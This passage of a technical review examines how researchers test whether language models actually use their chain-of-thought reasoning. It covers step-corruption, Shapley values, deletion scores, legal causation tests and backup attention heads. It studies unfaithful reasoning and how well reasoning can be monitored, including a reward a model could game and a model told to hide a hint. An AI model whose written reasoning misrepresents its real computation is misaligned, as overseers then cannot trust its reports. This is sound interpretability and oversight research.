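Corrupting a number can create the opposite error to the one described so far, because the test can make it look as if the model used its original reasoning when it didn't. A model might answer from its unwritten computation as long as the text agrees with it, and switch to the text when the two conflict. Its answer would then change because it used the corrupted step, even though it had not used the original.

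Lanham and colleagues infer from a changed answer that the model is probably not ignoring its trace. That is right about the edited trace, but a changed answer is weaker evidence about the original, and weakest when the edit adds a claim the original never made. Some of the edits in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* assert a wrong option with false certainty. If the model then adopts that option, the result shows only that confident text can change its answer. Kang and colleagues point to a similar problem in work by Makelov and colleagues on a network's activations, where changing an unimportant representation can activate a dormant pathway and alter the output.

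A multiple-choice format can hide a mistake that the model followed. In Lanham's television question, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model correctly worked out that 20% of 30% is 6%. The options didn't include 6%, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but the original answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have answered 7.2% again, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had used the mistake throughout its calculation.

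Kang and colleagues also object that the score counts an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, even when the model reached it by openly correcting the error. Such a model is reasoning from the text, as is one that carries the error through to a different answer.

### Errors near the end of the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether the position of an error matters. They corrupted one step, cut everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Their measure of preference is a margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the best wrong one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. They call their measure normalised logit difference decay, or NLDD:

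NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 8 to 2, the NLDD is 75. A score of 0 means the corruption made no difference, and a negative score means it made the model favour the right answer more strongly. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.

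They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, simple logic and GSM8K. They report that the effect of corrupting a step peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, and that later steps had little effect or a negative one. On that basis, they suggest that developers could cut the last 15% to 30% of the trace. But in their results, the peak ranged from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For two of the models on the logic task, the peak was the last step, so there were no later steps to cut.

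A low score for a late step is also ambiguous. Six intact steps come before a corrupted step 7, compared with only one before a corrupted step 2. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier steps may already have been enough to produce the answer, so a low score doesn't establish whether the model used the late step.

The addition traces studied by Kang and colleagues end by stating the total twice: "So the sum is 546. In final, output only '546'." When the researchers changed only the last 546, the model always gave the original answer. When they changed both, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time. Changing only the last number would have suggested that the model did not use the end of the trace.

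Other studies disagree about how an error's position affects the result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the share of errors carried through fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by about 52% and one in step 2 lowered it by about 15%. The studies used different models and edits. Some of the conflict may also come from intact copies of the corrupted number, since a final step that repeats an earlier result has a copy before it, while one that calculates the answer for the first time does not.

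### Sharing credit between redundant numbers

Gao realised that changing one number at a time would miss this kind of redundancy. If a model takes a value from several places in the text and uses the most common one, changing any one of them hardly affects the output. Gao therefore used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's gain among its members.

To calculate them, start with every part of the text removed and restore the parts one at a time. Record how much the outcome improves when each part returns, repeat this for every possible order, and take each part's average. In symbols, let n be the number of parts, and let v(C) be the outcome when only the parts in the set C are intact. The Shapley value of part i is

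φ(i) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of parts in C. The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in C come before i.

Suppose three copies of a number agree, and any one is enough for the model to write the right result. The first copy restored raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third of the credit. Removing the copies one at a time would give each zero credit.

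The overdetermination version of the toy model, Y = T or S, works the same way. Whichever of T and S returns first raises Y from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, because the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, T and S get half the credit each.

Kang's two copies of 511 give an example with real data. The model switched to the altered sum 9.4% of the time when only the first copy was changed, 21.1% when only the second was changed, and 100% when both were. The outcome here is the rate at which the model avoids the altered sum, which I assume is 1 when both copies are intact.

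- Restoring the first copy raises the outcome from 0 to 0.789 if it returns first, and from 0.906 to 1 if it returns second. The average is 0.44.
- Restoring the second copy raises the outcome from 0 to 0.906 if it returns first, and from 0.789 to 1 if it returns second. The average is 0.56.

Changing one copy at a time would have credited them with only 0.09 and 0.21, although together they completely determined the result.

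For the Shapley calculations, Gao replaced numbers with underscores instead of shifting them, and measured the log-probability of each later number. In a sample passage, credit was more spread out for more capable models. The entropy of the credit was 0.80 for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. This fits the idea that larger models draw on more redundant sources, but it comes from a single passage.

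The method takes a lot of computation because each added number doubles the combinations to test. Ten numbers require about a thousand combinations and twenty about a million, though testers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Gao also scaled the credit for each later number to add up to 1, so the scores give each source's share of the influence but not how large the influence was.

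### Why the outcomes can't identify a backup

Shapley values correct the null result that a single edit would give for T, raising its share from zero to one half. They don't show whether the other half belongs to a second working cause or to a backup that never ran.

In the preemption version, Y = T or B, where B = (R and not T). Substituting for B gives Y = T or (R and not T), which is equivalent to Y = T or R. X stands for the other route, which is S under overdetermination and R under preemption.

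| T | X | Y under overdetermination (X = S) | Y under preemption (X = R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Shapley value depends only on these outcomes, so T and X get one half each in both versions. Under preemption, the idle backup therefore gets as much credit as the reasoning that produced the answer. Any other score calculated from the table would also be the same for both versions, because their tables are identical. Recording probabilities instead of single answers makes no difference if the probabilities in every row are also the same for both versions.

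The roles could also be reversed, with the silent route producing the answer and the model turning to the written line only if that route failed. The table would be the same, so the written line would get half the credit although the model never used it. This is the more serious mistake for a test of whether a model used its reasoning.

Kang's copies raise the same problem. When the two copies disagreed, the model mostly followed neither, and Kang and colleagues think it worked out the sum from the original numbers. The calculation above treats the copies as the cause of those results, although a backup probably produced them. The tester needs to know whether the backup ran to tell it from a working cause, and the table doesn't record that.

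A tester who can edit only the text cannot turn off the silent route, so under either structure the answer is the same whether all the written numbers are intact or none are. Shapley values always add up to the difference between those two outcomes, which here is zero. The repair therefore works for redundancy within the text, such as repeated numbers, but not for redundancy between the text and the rest of the network.

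### Word order and the cost of repair

A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume the parts can join in any order, whereas order matters in language. Taken literally, the objection fails, because the calculation varies the order in which numbers are restored, not their positions in the text. A related problem is that the model wrote the later numbers after reading the earlier ones, so blanking out 511 while keeping 541 produces a text the model would hardly ever write. Gao accepts that blanks and wrong numbers may make the model behave atypically.

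Another commenter argued that testers should weight a model's sensitivity to a token by the computation needed to reproduce that token. Copying a number takes almost no computation, so it is neither surprising nor worrying if a model ignores a corrupted copy. It would be more informative if the model ignored a corrupted result of a long calculation. The commenter suggested measuring this computation by how many forward passes the model needs to produce the number when asked for it separately, and replacing a number everywhere it appears instead of in one place.

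Kang's results show that changing every copy of the number is a clear improvement. Weighting by cost helps show how much the model needs its written reasoning, but not whether it used a particular step.

### Removing one unit at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) presents a method called AttriCoT that needs much less computation. It divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences, and removes them one at a time. The researchers measure how each removal changes the log-probability of every later unit in the original text, without having the model write anything new. They then fit a linear equation for each later unit, with a coefficient for the influence of each earlier unit.

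AttriCoT maps the influence of each step on every later step and on the answer. Researchers can use this map to trace chains of dependence, which is how Lewis dealt with early preemption. AttriCoT removes text without inserting an error, so there is no wrong number for the model to correct, but the model can still recover the missing information from other sources.

It handles overdetermination badly, because two units that are each enough for a later one both get a coefficient of zero. Wei and colleagues list the simplicity of single removals and linear equations among their limitations. They also tested a version that adds removals of randomly chosen pairs. Given all four rows of the table for Y = T or S, a linear fit would assign T and S one half each, the same as their Shapley values. But this version samples only as many pairs as there are units. With 41 units there are 820 possible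 pairs, so it has a 5% chance of testing any particular pair, and it would still miss three agreeing copies.

The researchers judged the methods by removing the highest-ranked units together and measuring how far the log-probability of later text fell. Adding pairs improved this result by less than 1% on GSM8K. Redundant pairs may be rare in these traces, or the random sample may have missed most of them.

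## Deleting one step at a time

AttriCoT needs a model's probabilities, which the developers of many leading models do not release. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty avoid this problem by recording only whether the answer changes. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, covering review sentiment, grade-school maths, news topics, medicine, common sense and science. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task, so outsiders can run it on commercial models.

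### A score for necessity and sufficiency

Each model reasoned step by step and answered. Basu and Chakraborty split the trace into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. For every step, they asked for the answer once with that step missing and once with only that step present. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead back to the original answer on their own. The score combines the two:

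score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| Kimi-K2.5, GSM8K | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| o4-mini, GSM8K | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| o4-mini, sentiment | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |

Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and GPT-5.4's reasoning about sentiment decorative. They put Kimi-K2.5's reasoning about maths in a third class, scaffolding. Kimi's accuracy on GSM8K was 94 percentage points higher with reasoning than without, yet deleting a step almost never changed its answer. They conclude that Kimi benefits from the structure of the reasoning, not its content.

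Suppose a model needs every step of a five-step chain, and no single step is enough to give the answer. Each step has necessity 1 and sufficiency 0, so its score is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Now suppose the model uses all five steps, but each is enough by itself. Each step has necessity 0, because deleting it doesn't change the answer, and sufficiency 1, so its score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. The formula therefore classifies all five steps as decorative, even though each is a working cause of the overdetermined answer.

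One of the study's experiments suggests that this matters in practice. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single sentiment word and others with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". With conflicting cues, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. They infer that conflict makes these models reason genuinely, but a model that weighed its written steps on every review would show the same pattern, because deleting one step can change the verdict when the steps conflict but not when they all support the same verdict.

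### What the model could still see

Sufficiency may also be high because the model ignores the step and answers from the question. The sentiment prompts included the full review in both tests, even when the model was instructed to rely only on the one step shown. GPT-5.4 called the review "very, very slow" negative whichever of its five steps it saw, and it would probably have done so with no step at all. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose sufficiency on sentiment was 96.7%, was about one percentage point more accurate when it answered without reasoning. A figure like 98.2% therefore needs to be compared with the result from the same prompt with the review but no steps.

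The figures for o4-mini are odd in the opposite direction. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so the figures imply that o4-mini reversed its verdict more than 98% of the time when given a review and one of its own sentences about it. Random guessing would have reversed it half the time. More likely, many of these runs ended without an answer that the scoring software could read. The maths prompts had the same structure, so the same fault could have produced o4-mini's high score on GSM8K. The model answered all the medical questions correctly, so it is unlikely to have failed at grade-school problems when given one correct step.

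*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the high necessity figures. The team deleted single steps from DeepSeek-R1's GSM8K traces 698 times, and none of the deletions mattered. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, 4.4% of deletions mattered, while Basu and Chakraborty report 91.3% and 92.5% for two larger models trained the same way. The two studies divide traces into steps differently and test different models, but a gap this wide probably comes at least partly from how each team asks the model for its answer.

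Kimi's gain from reasoning has a similar weakness. Kimi scored 3% on sentiment without reasoning and 79% with it. A model that couldn't judge sentiment would score about 50% by guessing. To score 3%, it must either choose the wrong label almost every time, which requires knowing the right one, or give replies that the software can't score. Basu and Chakraborty tested for a format problem with three prompts, including a system message asking for exactly one word. Kimi scored 0% with all three. They take this as ruling out a format problem, but 0% is even further from chance, which suggests that there is one.

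Kimi's 2% on GSM8K without reasoning is plausible on its own, because a guessed number is rarely right. But it comes from the same set-up, so unread answers may account for much of the 94-point gain. If the gain is real, Kimi needs its trace as a whole but rarely needs any particular step. Redundancy among the steps would produce this result without making their content irrelevant.

### An upper limit read as a lower limit

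Basu and Chakraborty answer the objection about redundancy with what they call a redundancy bound. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient, then deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on sentiment was 0.1%, or 1/1,000. They conclude that redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 separate routes to a verdict of "positive" or "negative", which is absurd.

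The argument fails because disrupting a route doesn't always change the answer. If there are two independent sufficient routes, deleting a step disrupts one, but the other still produces the same answer, so necessity is 0, not one half. It is also 0 with more than two routes.

Another problem is that Basu and Chakraborty write the inequality correctly, as an upper limit on k, but then read it as a lower limit. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore means at most 1,000 routes, and two would satisfy that limit. The few deletions that did change GPT-5.4's answer could come from a few traces with only one route, while every other trace had two. On the sentiment task, the two routes could be the written reasoning and the review itself.

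The bound therefore gives no reason to reject redundancy. The bound's failure also does not show that GPT-5.4 used its steps, because necessity would also be near 0 if the model had ignored them.

Basu and Chakraborty offer a second version of the argument based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. They ask how much a step reveals about the answer beyond what the question and all the other steps already reveal. If two steps carry the same information, neither adds anything to the other and both score zero, so this measure misses the same causes as deleting one step at a time.

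### Training a model to need its steps

The study also proposes a training method called contrastive step reinforcement. The method drops a random step from the trace and has the model answer again. It rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same.

This reward penalises redundant reasoning even when the model uses it. In the toy model, the reward is higher for Y = T than for Y = T or S, although T is enough to produce the answer in both. Suppose a model calculates a total, checks it by a second method and relies on both results. If a step is deleted from one calculation, the other still gives the answer, so the model gets more reward by leaving out the check. It could also get the reward by learning to change its answer whenever it notices a missing step, without changing how it reasons from an intact trace.

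A model that has to write in order to reach its answer is easier to monitor, which is an argument for the method. The drawback is that nothing then catches a wrong step. In Basu and Chakraborty's data, models with higher scores more often agreed with a wrong answer that a tester attached to their reasoning, which is weak evidence of this problem. The correlation across 11 models was 0.53 (p = 0.09), so it may be due to chance.

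They tried the method only on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 problems, and did not measure step necessity afterwards. One version adds what they call a formal guarantee, a minimum for how far dropping a step must shift the model's answer probabilities. They measure the shift with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and never negative. They set the minimum at −0.05, so training could not have violated it. The measured shift stayed at 0.0000035, so dropping a step still made almost no difference to this model's answers.

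### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

Philosophers and legal theorists handle redundant causes differently, by asking what a cause contributes to a set of conditions. J. L. Mackie's example is a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit wasn't enough by itself, because the fire also needed other conditions, such as flammable material nearby. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. The set was unnecessary, because the house could have burned down in some other way. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

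The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test for courts, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the effect, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

To apply the test to a trace, suppose that four friends each buy a £9 ticket and a £4 snack, and a model has to find the total. It writes five steps and then answers £52:

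1. Four tickets cost £36.
2. Four snacks cost £16.
3. Each friend spends £13.
4. There are four friends.
5. The cinema is near the station.

Suppose also that the model can't get the answer from the question alone, and gives it only when it has both steps 1 and 2 or both steps 3 and 4. Deleting any one step doesn't change the answer, so necessity and the Basu-Chakraborty score are both 0. Under NESS, however, steps 1 to 4 are causes and step 5 isn't. Steps 1 and 2 are together enough for the answer, and neither is enough without the other. The same holds for steps 3 and 4. Step 5 belongs to some sufficient sets, such as steps 1, 2 and 5, but removing it never makes a set insufficient.

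A full search has to test every combination of steps. Five steps have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which 14 are sufficient here. n steps have 2ⁿ combinations, the same growth that makes Shapley values slow to compute. A trace with 86 steps has about 8 × 10²⁵.

A faster search deletes steps in order and restores a step only if deleting it changes the answer, so it needs just one test per step. In the cinema trace, starting from step 1, the search deletes steps 1 and 2 without effect and ends with steps 3 and 4. Starting from step 5, it ends with steps 1 and 2. Each search correctly identifies two causes, but neither is evidence that the other two steps aren't causes.

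The set approach also leads to a graded measure. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was needed, yet each was a cause of the victory. Halpern's measure, developed with Hana Chockler, assigns a cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

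In the cinema trace, deleting only step 3 makes the answer depend on step 1, so step 1 has a responsibility of 1/2 and step 5 has none. If k separate routes are each sufficient for the answer, a tester must disrupt k − 1 of them before the answer depends on the last, so each step on a route has a responsibility of 1/k. The redundancy bound attributes this quantity to necessity.

### Sufficient in what sense?

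Halpern objects that informal accounts of this kind leave the meaning of "sufficient condition" open. The problem becomes serious with preemption. In the toy model's preemption version (Y = T or B), if we know the backup is ready (R = 1), we can deduce that the answer will appear, because either T or B will produce it. If this kind of deduction is enough for sufficiency, R is a sufficient set by itself, and the idle backup counts as a cause.

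Wright avoids this by distinguishing lawful from causal sufficiency, a distinction Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. A set is lawfully sufficient if the effect follows from it logically. It is causally sufficient only if it leads to the effect through causal laws whose conditions all actually held. The law by which the backup produces the answer requires the written route to fail, and that route didn't fail.

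Beckers expresses causal sufficiency in structural equations. A set directly suffices for Y only if the equation for Y gives the actual result whatever values the other variables take. T = 1 meets this condition, because Y is then 1 whether B is 0 or 1. R = 1 does not, because Y is 0 if T and B are both set to 0. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives another formal version of NESS and finds that it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition on every example in Halpern and Pearl's paper.

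Beckers also combines NESS with a requirement that a cause make some counterfactual difference. This requirement is weaker than in an earlier combination by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, where it was too strict and led to wrong verdicts in standard cases of preemption unless the account also used timing or probabilities.

Deleting sentences can't switch off B, so even an empty trace is sufficient, and no step can be a necessary element of a sufficient set. The repair therefore fails, as Shapley values do, for steps that are redundant with a silent route. These probably include GPT-5.4's steps on sentiment, because the review alone is likely to be enough.

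### When a trace derives its answer twice

Long reasoning traces often contain several derivations of the same result. Zhai and colleagues measured this in 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and competition maths. They truncated each trace after every step and asked for the answer. They defined redundancy as the share of a trace's steps that come after the earliest cut that produced the right answer. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight pairings of model and task, the first step was enough to produce the right answer for at least half the traces.

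In one extreme example, DeepSeek-R1 had to find a + b, given that log x² is defined when x < a or x > b. In its first step, R1 wrote that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0 and their sum is 0. It then wrote 85 more steps. These included about a dozen further derivations of the result, a question about the logarithm's base, and a possible reading of the expression as the logarithm of 2 to base x, before R1 returned to its original answer. A judge, which is a model that reads the shortened trace and answers the problem, needed only the first step.

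Zhai and colleagues never tested an empty trace, so the judge may not always have needed even that. In another example, the first of 141 steps was enough, although it only set up the counting method. The judge must have done the rest silently or solved the problem from the question. Redundancy also depended on the judge. It was 90.6% when Qwen3-30B read the openings of its own GSM8K traces, but 33.5% when GPT-4o-mini read them. If those openings had stated the answer plainly, GPT-4o-mini should have found it nearly as often.

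In the logarithm trace, though, the first step contains a complete solution. The later derivations could relate to it in several ways. R1 might have used both an early and a late derivation, either of which was enough, making the answer overdetermined. The first step might have fixed the answer at 0, so that the later derivations were preempted. R1 might have copied the most recent statement of the result, which would make the first derivation the backup. Some later steps might also have repeated the first step's conclusion without rederiving it, making them links in a single causal chain. Cutting the trace after step 1 gives the same answer in every case.

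Dyrkolbotn proposes the principle of presumption for such situations, which roughly allows one to treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. The first step's sufficiency isn't such evidence, since the step would also be sufficient if both derivations were operating. By this rule, a tester shouldn't dismiss the later derivations as preempted without further evidence. The tester might get some by changing the result of one derivation at a time, and then of both together, provided the change doesn't itself trigger a repair.

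Truncation can also miss steps that protected the answer. Suppose one step raises the alternative reading of the logarithm and a later step rejects it. Deleting both leaves the answer at 0, but deleting only the rejection might leave the model with the wrong reading. In that case, the rejection was a cause of the answer in the full trace. Single deletions can detect such steps. On the competition problems, deleting a single step from R1's traces changed the answer 8.3% of the time, although 69% of its steps were classed as redundant under truncation.

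Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether a step was useless to write from whether the model still needs it, and claim to measure only the second. Their explanation for long traces also gives some reason to think the extra steps are useful. Training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length, so another attempt can only raise the chance of success. On this account, a second derivation is worth writing because the first might be wrong, even if the first turns out to be right.

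### Separating faithfulness from efficiency

A low Basu-Chakraborty score can mean that the model ignores its trace or that the trace contains more steps than the answer requires. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, score these properties separately. They have another language model read the trace and list, for each step and for the answer, a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to derive it, called its support. A step is off-path if no chain of supports links it to the answer.

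They then compare the tested model's predictions in three contexts. For the answer, these are the question with all the steps, the question with only the supporting steps, and the question alone. Let D₁ be the KL divergence between the first two sets of predictions and D₂ the divergence between the last two. Unfaithfulness is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If D₁ is 0.1 and D₂ is 0.9, 10% of the measured dependence comes from text outside the support. Summing the same quantities over every step gives a score for the whole trace. Inefficiency is the share of the total that comes from predicting off-path steps.

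The scores responded to controlled changes. Liu and colleagues privately told Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the unfaithfulness score for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the score for the whole trace did not rise. In a separate test, an instruction to avoid unnecessary reasoning cut inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7%, and an instruction to expand on off-path steps raised it to 48.5%.

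Training reduced inefficiency much more than unfaithfulness. To improve efficiency, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on examples with the off-path steps removed. Its inefficiency on MATH was 10.0%, compared with 16.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy was the same. Training for faithfulness lowered unfaithfulness only from 19.8% to 19.7%, well within the margin of error. Combining the two methods lowered it to 18.3%, still above the 17.3% the model had before any fine-tuning.

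In the cinema trace, the separate scores avoid one problem with the Basu-Chakraborty score. Suppose the reader model lists steps 1 and 2 as the support. If those two steps alone make £52 as probable as the full trace does, D₁ is 0 and the answer counts as fully faithful despite the redundancy. Steps 3 and 4 are then classed as off-path, although the model may have used them too.

The method still can't show which derivation the model used. If the model used steps 3 and 4, and would have used steps 1 and 2 only if those were missing, D₁ would still be 0 and the answer would be attributed to steps 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues found that three different reader models largely agreed about which steps support which. That makes the list of supporting steps a reliable account of the text's logic, but the readers were given only the text, so they couldn't observe which steps the tested model had used.

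## Attention heads that take over when others are switched off

Text edits can't switch off a silent route or a backup, but by intervening on the network itself, researchers can switch off one component, measure how the others respond, and keep the others' outputs fixed if they choose. Two studies observed backups this way. Neither involved reasoning traces, but both show that a component can contribute much to the output in an ordinary run, even though removing it changes the output far less than that contribution would suggest.

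The components are mostly attention heads. A transformer has many layers, each with several heads. A head weights the earlier tokens and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. It adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are blocks of neurons between the attention layers that process each position separately. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt.

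### Backup heads for copying a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, predicts the name of the person who receives something in a sentence. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, but the text stops just before the recipient's name. The right continuation is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong one's) averaged 3.56.

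Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, "John".

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though the model should have lost most of its preference if the name movers had been the only route. The drop was small because other heads had started writing the right name to the output. The researchers selected the eight with the most direct influence and called them backup name movers.

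In the ordinary run, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the difference between their scores, so it can be active and still count as idle for this task. The four that resembled name movers fit the toy model's idle backup less well.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport a named player plays. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from the same layer on other prompts.

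One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when the layer is removed and later layers can change in response. The direct effect is the change when the layer is removed but every other component keeps its value from the ordinary run. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer would be expected to disrupt the layers that rely on it and so make the total effect larger.

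The later layers made up for much of the loss. In the middle of the network, where this effect was strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logits. For example, if an attention layer there contributed 10 logits to the answer, removing it would lower the answer's logit by only about 3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so they can arise in some other way.

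Some of the compensation came from another attention layer. When the researchers ablated layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The rest of the compensation came from late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down but did so less once that answer had weakened. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from these MLPs.

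### Backups and released brakes

An MLP that suppresses the answer is already active in the ordinary run, and removing the attention layer only leaves it less to counteract, so it is not a backup in the toy model's sense. Researchers have recently investigated how much of the apparent repair works this way.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by degrees. A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from a matching statement of the opposite truth value.

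A backup that switches on should do nothing until the core's signal falls below some level, and then respond. Most of the components they tested responded in proportion to the dose λ instead:

contribution = own + γλ

Here, "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the ordinary run (λ = 1), the component lowers the model's preference for the right verdict by 2. With the signal removed (λ = 0), the component raises that preference by 1. It looks like a backup that switched on when the signal was removed, although it follows the same rule in both runs.

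Sixty-eight of the 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the response is smooth and doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

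*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the two kinds of repair separately in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. With ten heads ablated, repair totaled 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from larger contributions by other components, and 0.14 from the network's final rescaling step. Weaker suppression therefore doesn't explain all of the repair, although a component that contributes more after the ablation may still be following a fixed rule like the one above.

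Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged either because a backup takes over or because another component that normally suppresses the answer now suppresses it less. A tester who sees only the output can't tell which happened, and the difference matters when the tester asks what the ablated component did in the ordinary run.

### What searches of single components miss

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He argues that ablating one component at a time finds the main component but misses its backup, which shows an effect only after the main one is off.

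The search finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect. In Chinchilla, about 30% of the loss remained, which is enough to detect. In GPT-2 small, a search that ignored changes below 10% would have missed all the name movers even if it had ablated them together.

Missing an idle backup head is a mistake if the goal is to find every way the network can produce the answer, but not if the goal is to find what produced it on this occasion. Wang and colleagues had the first goal, and they included the backup name movers in their circuit, the set of 26 heads they hold responsible for the task.

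"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether its circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is complete. It gives the example of a model with two identical routes, either of which gives the answer. A circuit that contains only one route performs as well as the model, so performance alone can't show that the other is missing. The test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checks whether both still perform alike. In the example, removing the included route leaves the circuit unable to give the answer, while the model can still use the other route. Random removals suggested that the GPT-2 circuit was complete, but a search for the worst cases found removals that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

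Mueller recommends similar searches over sets of components. He also suggests adding a component's signal to runs that lack it, as well as removing it from runs that have it. Adding the signal can reveal an overlooked route, but in the toy model it would reveal a second working cause and an idle backup equally well.

He also warns against chaining local effects together. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived without it. Lewis's method of tracing chains would count the boulder as a cause, and so could a map of influence between reasoning steps.

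Mueller's main caveat was that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where he expected effects to add up. Later work comes closer to documenting it but is not conclusive. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that at low doses, changing both neurons moved the other components by more than the two separate changes combined. They explain that when they change only one neuron, the other still carries part of the signal. The two neurons are partly redundant, but each had a measurable effect, so neither made the other dispensable. Kang and colleagues use "overdetermination" for earlier findings that answers often depend on both the question and the trace. Those findings show that both contribute, but not that either would have been enough alone.

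### The Halpern-Pearl definition

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate once it is gone. They suggest that theories of actual causation may help. The best-known such theory is the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it further. In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, given a causal model and the background conditions, if it meets three conditions:

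- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
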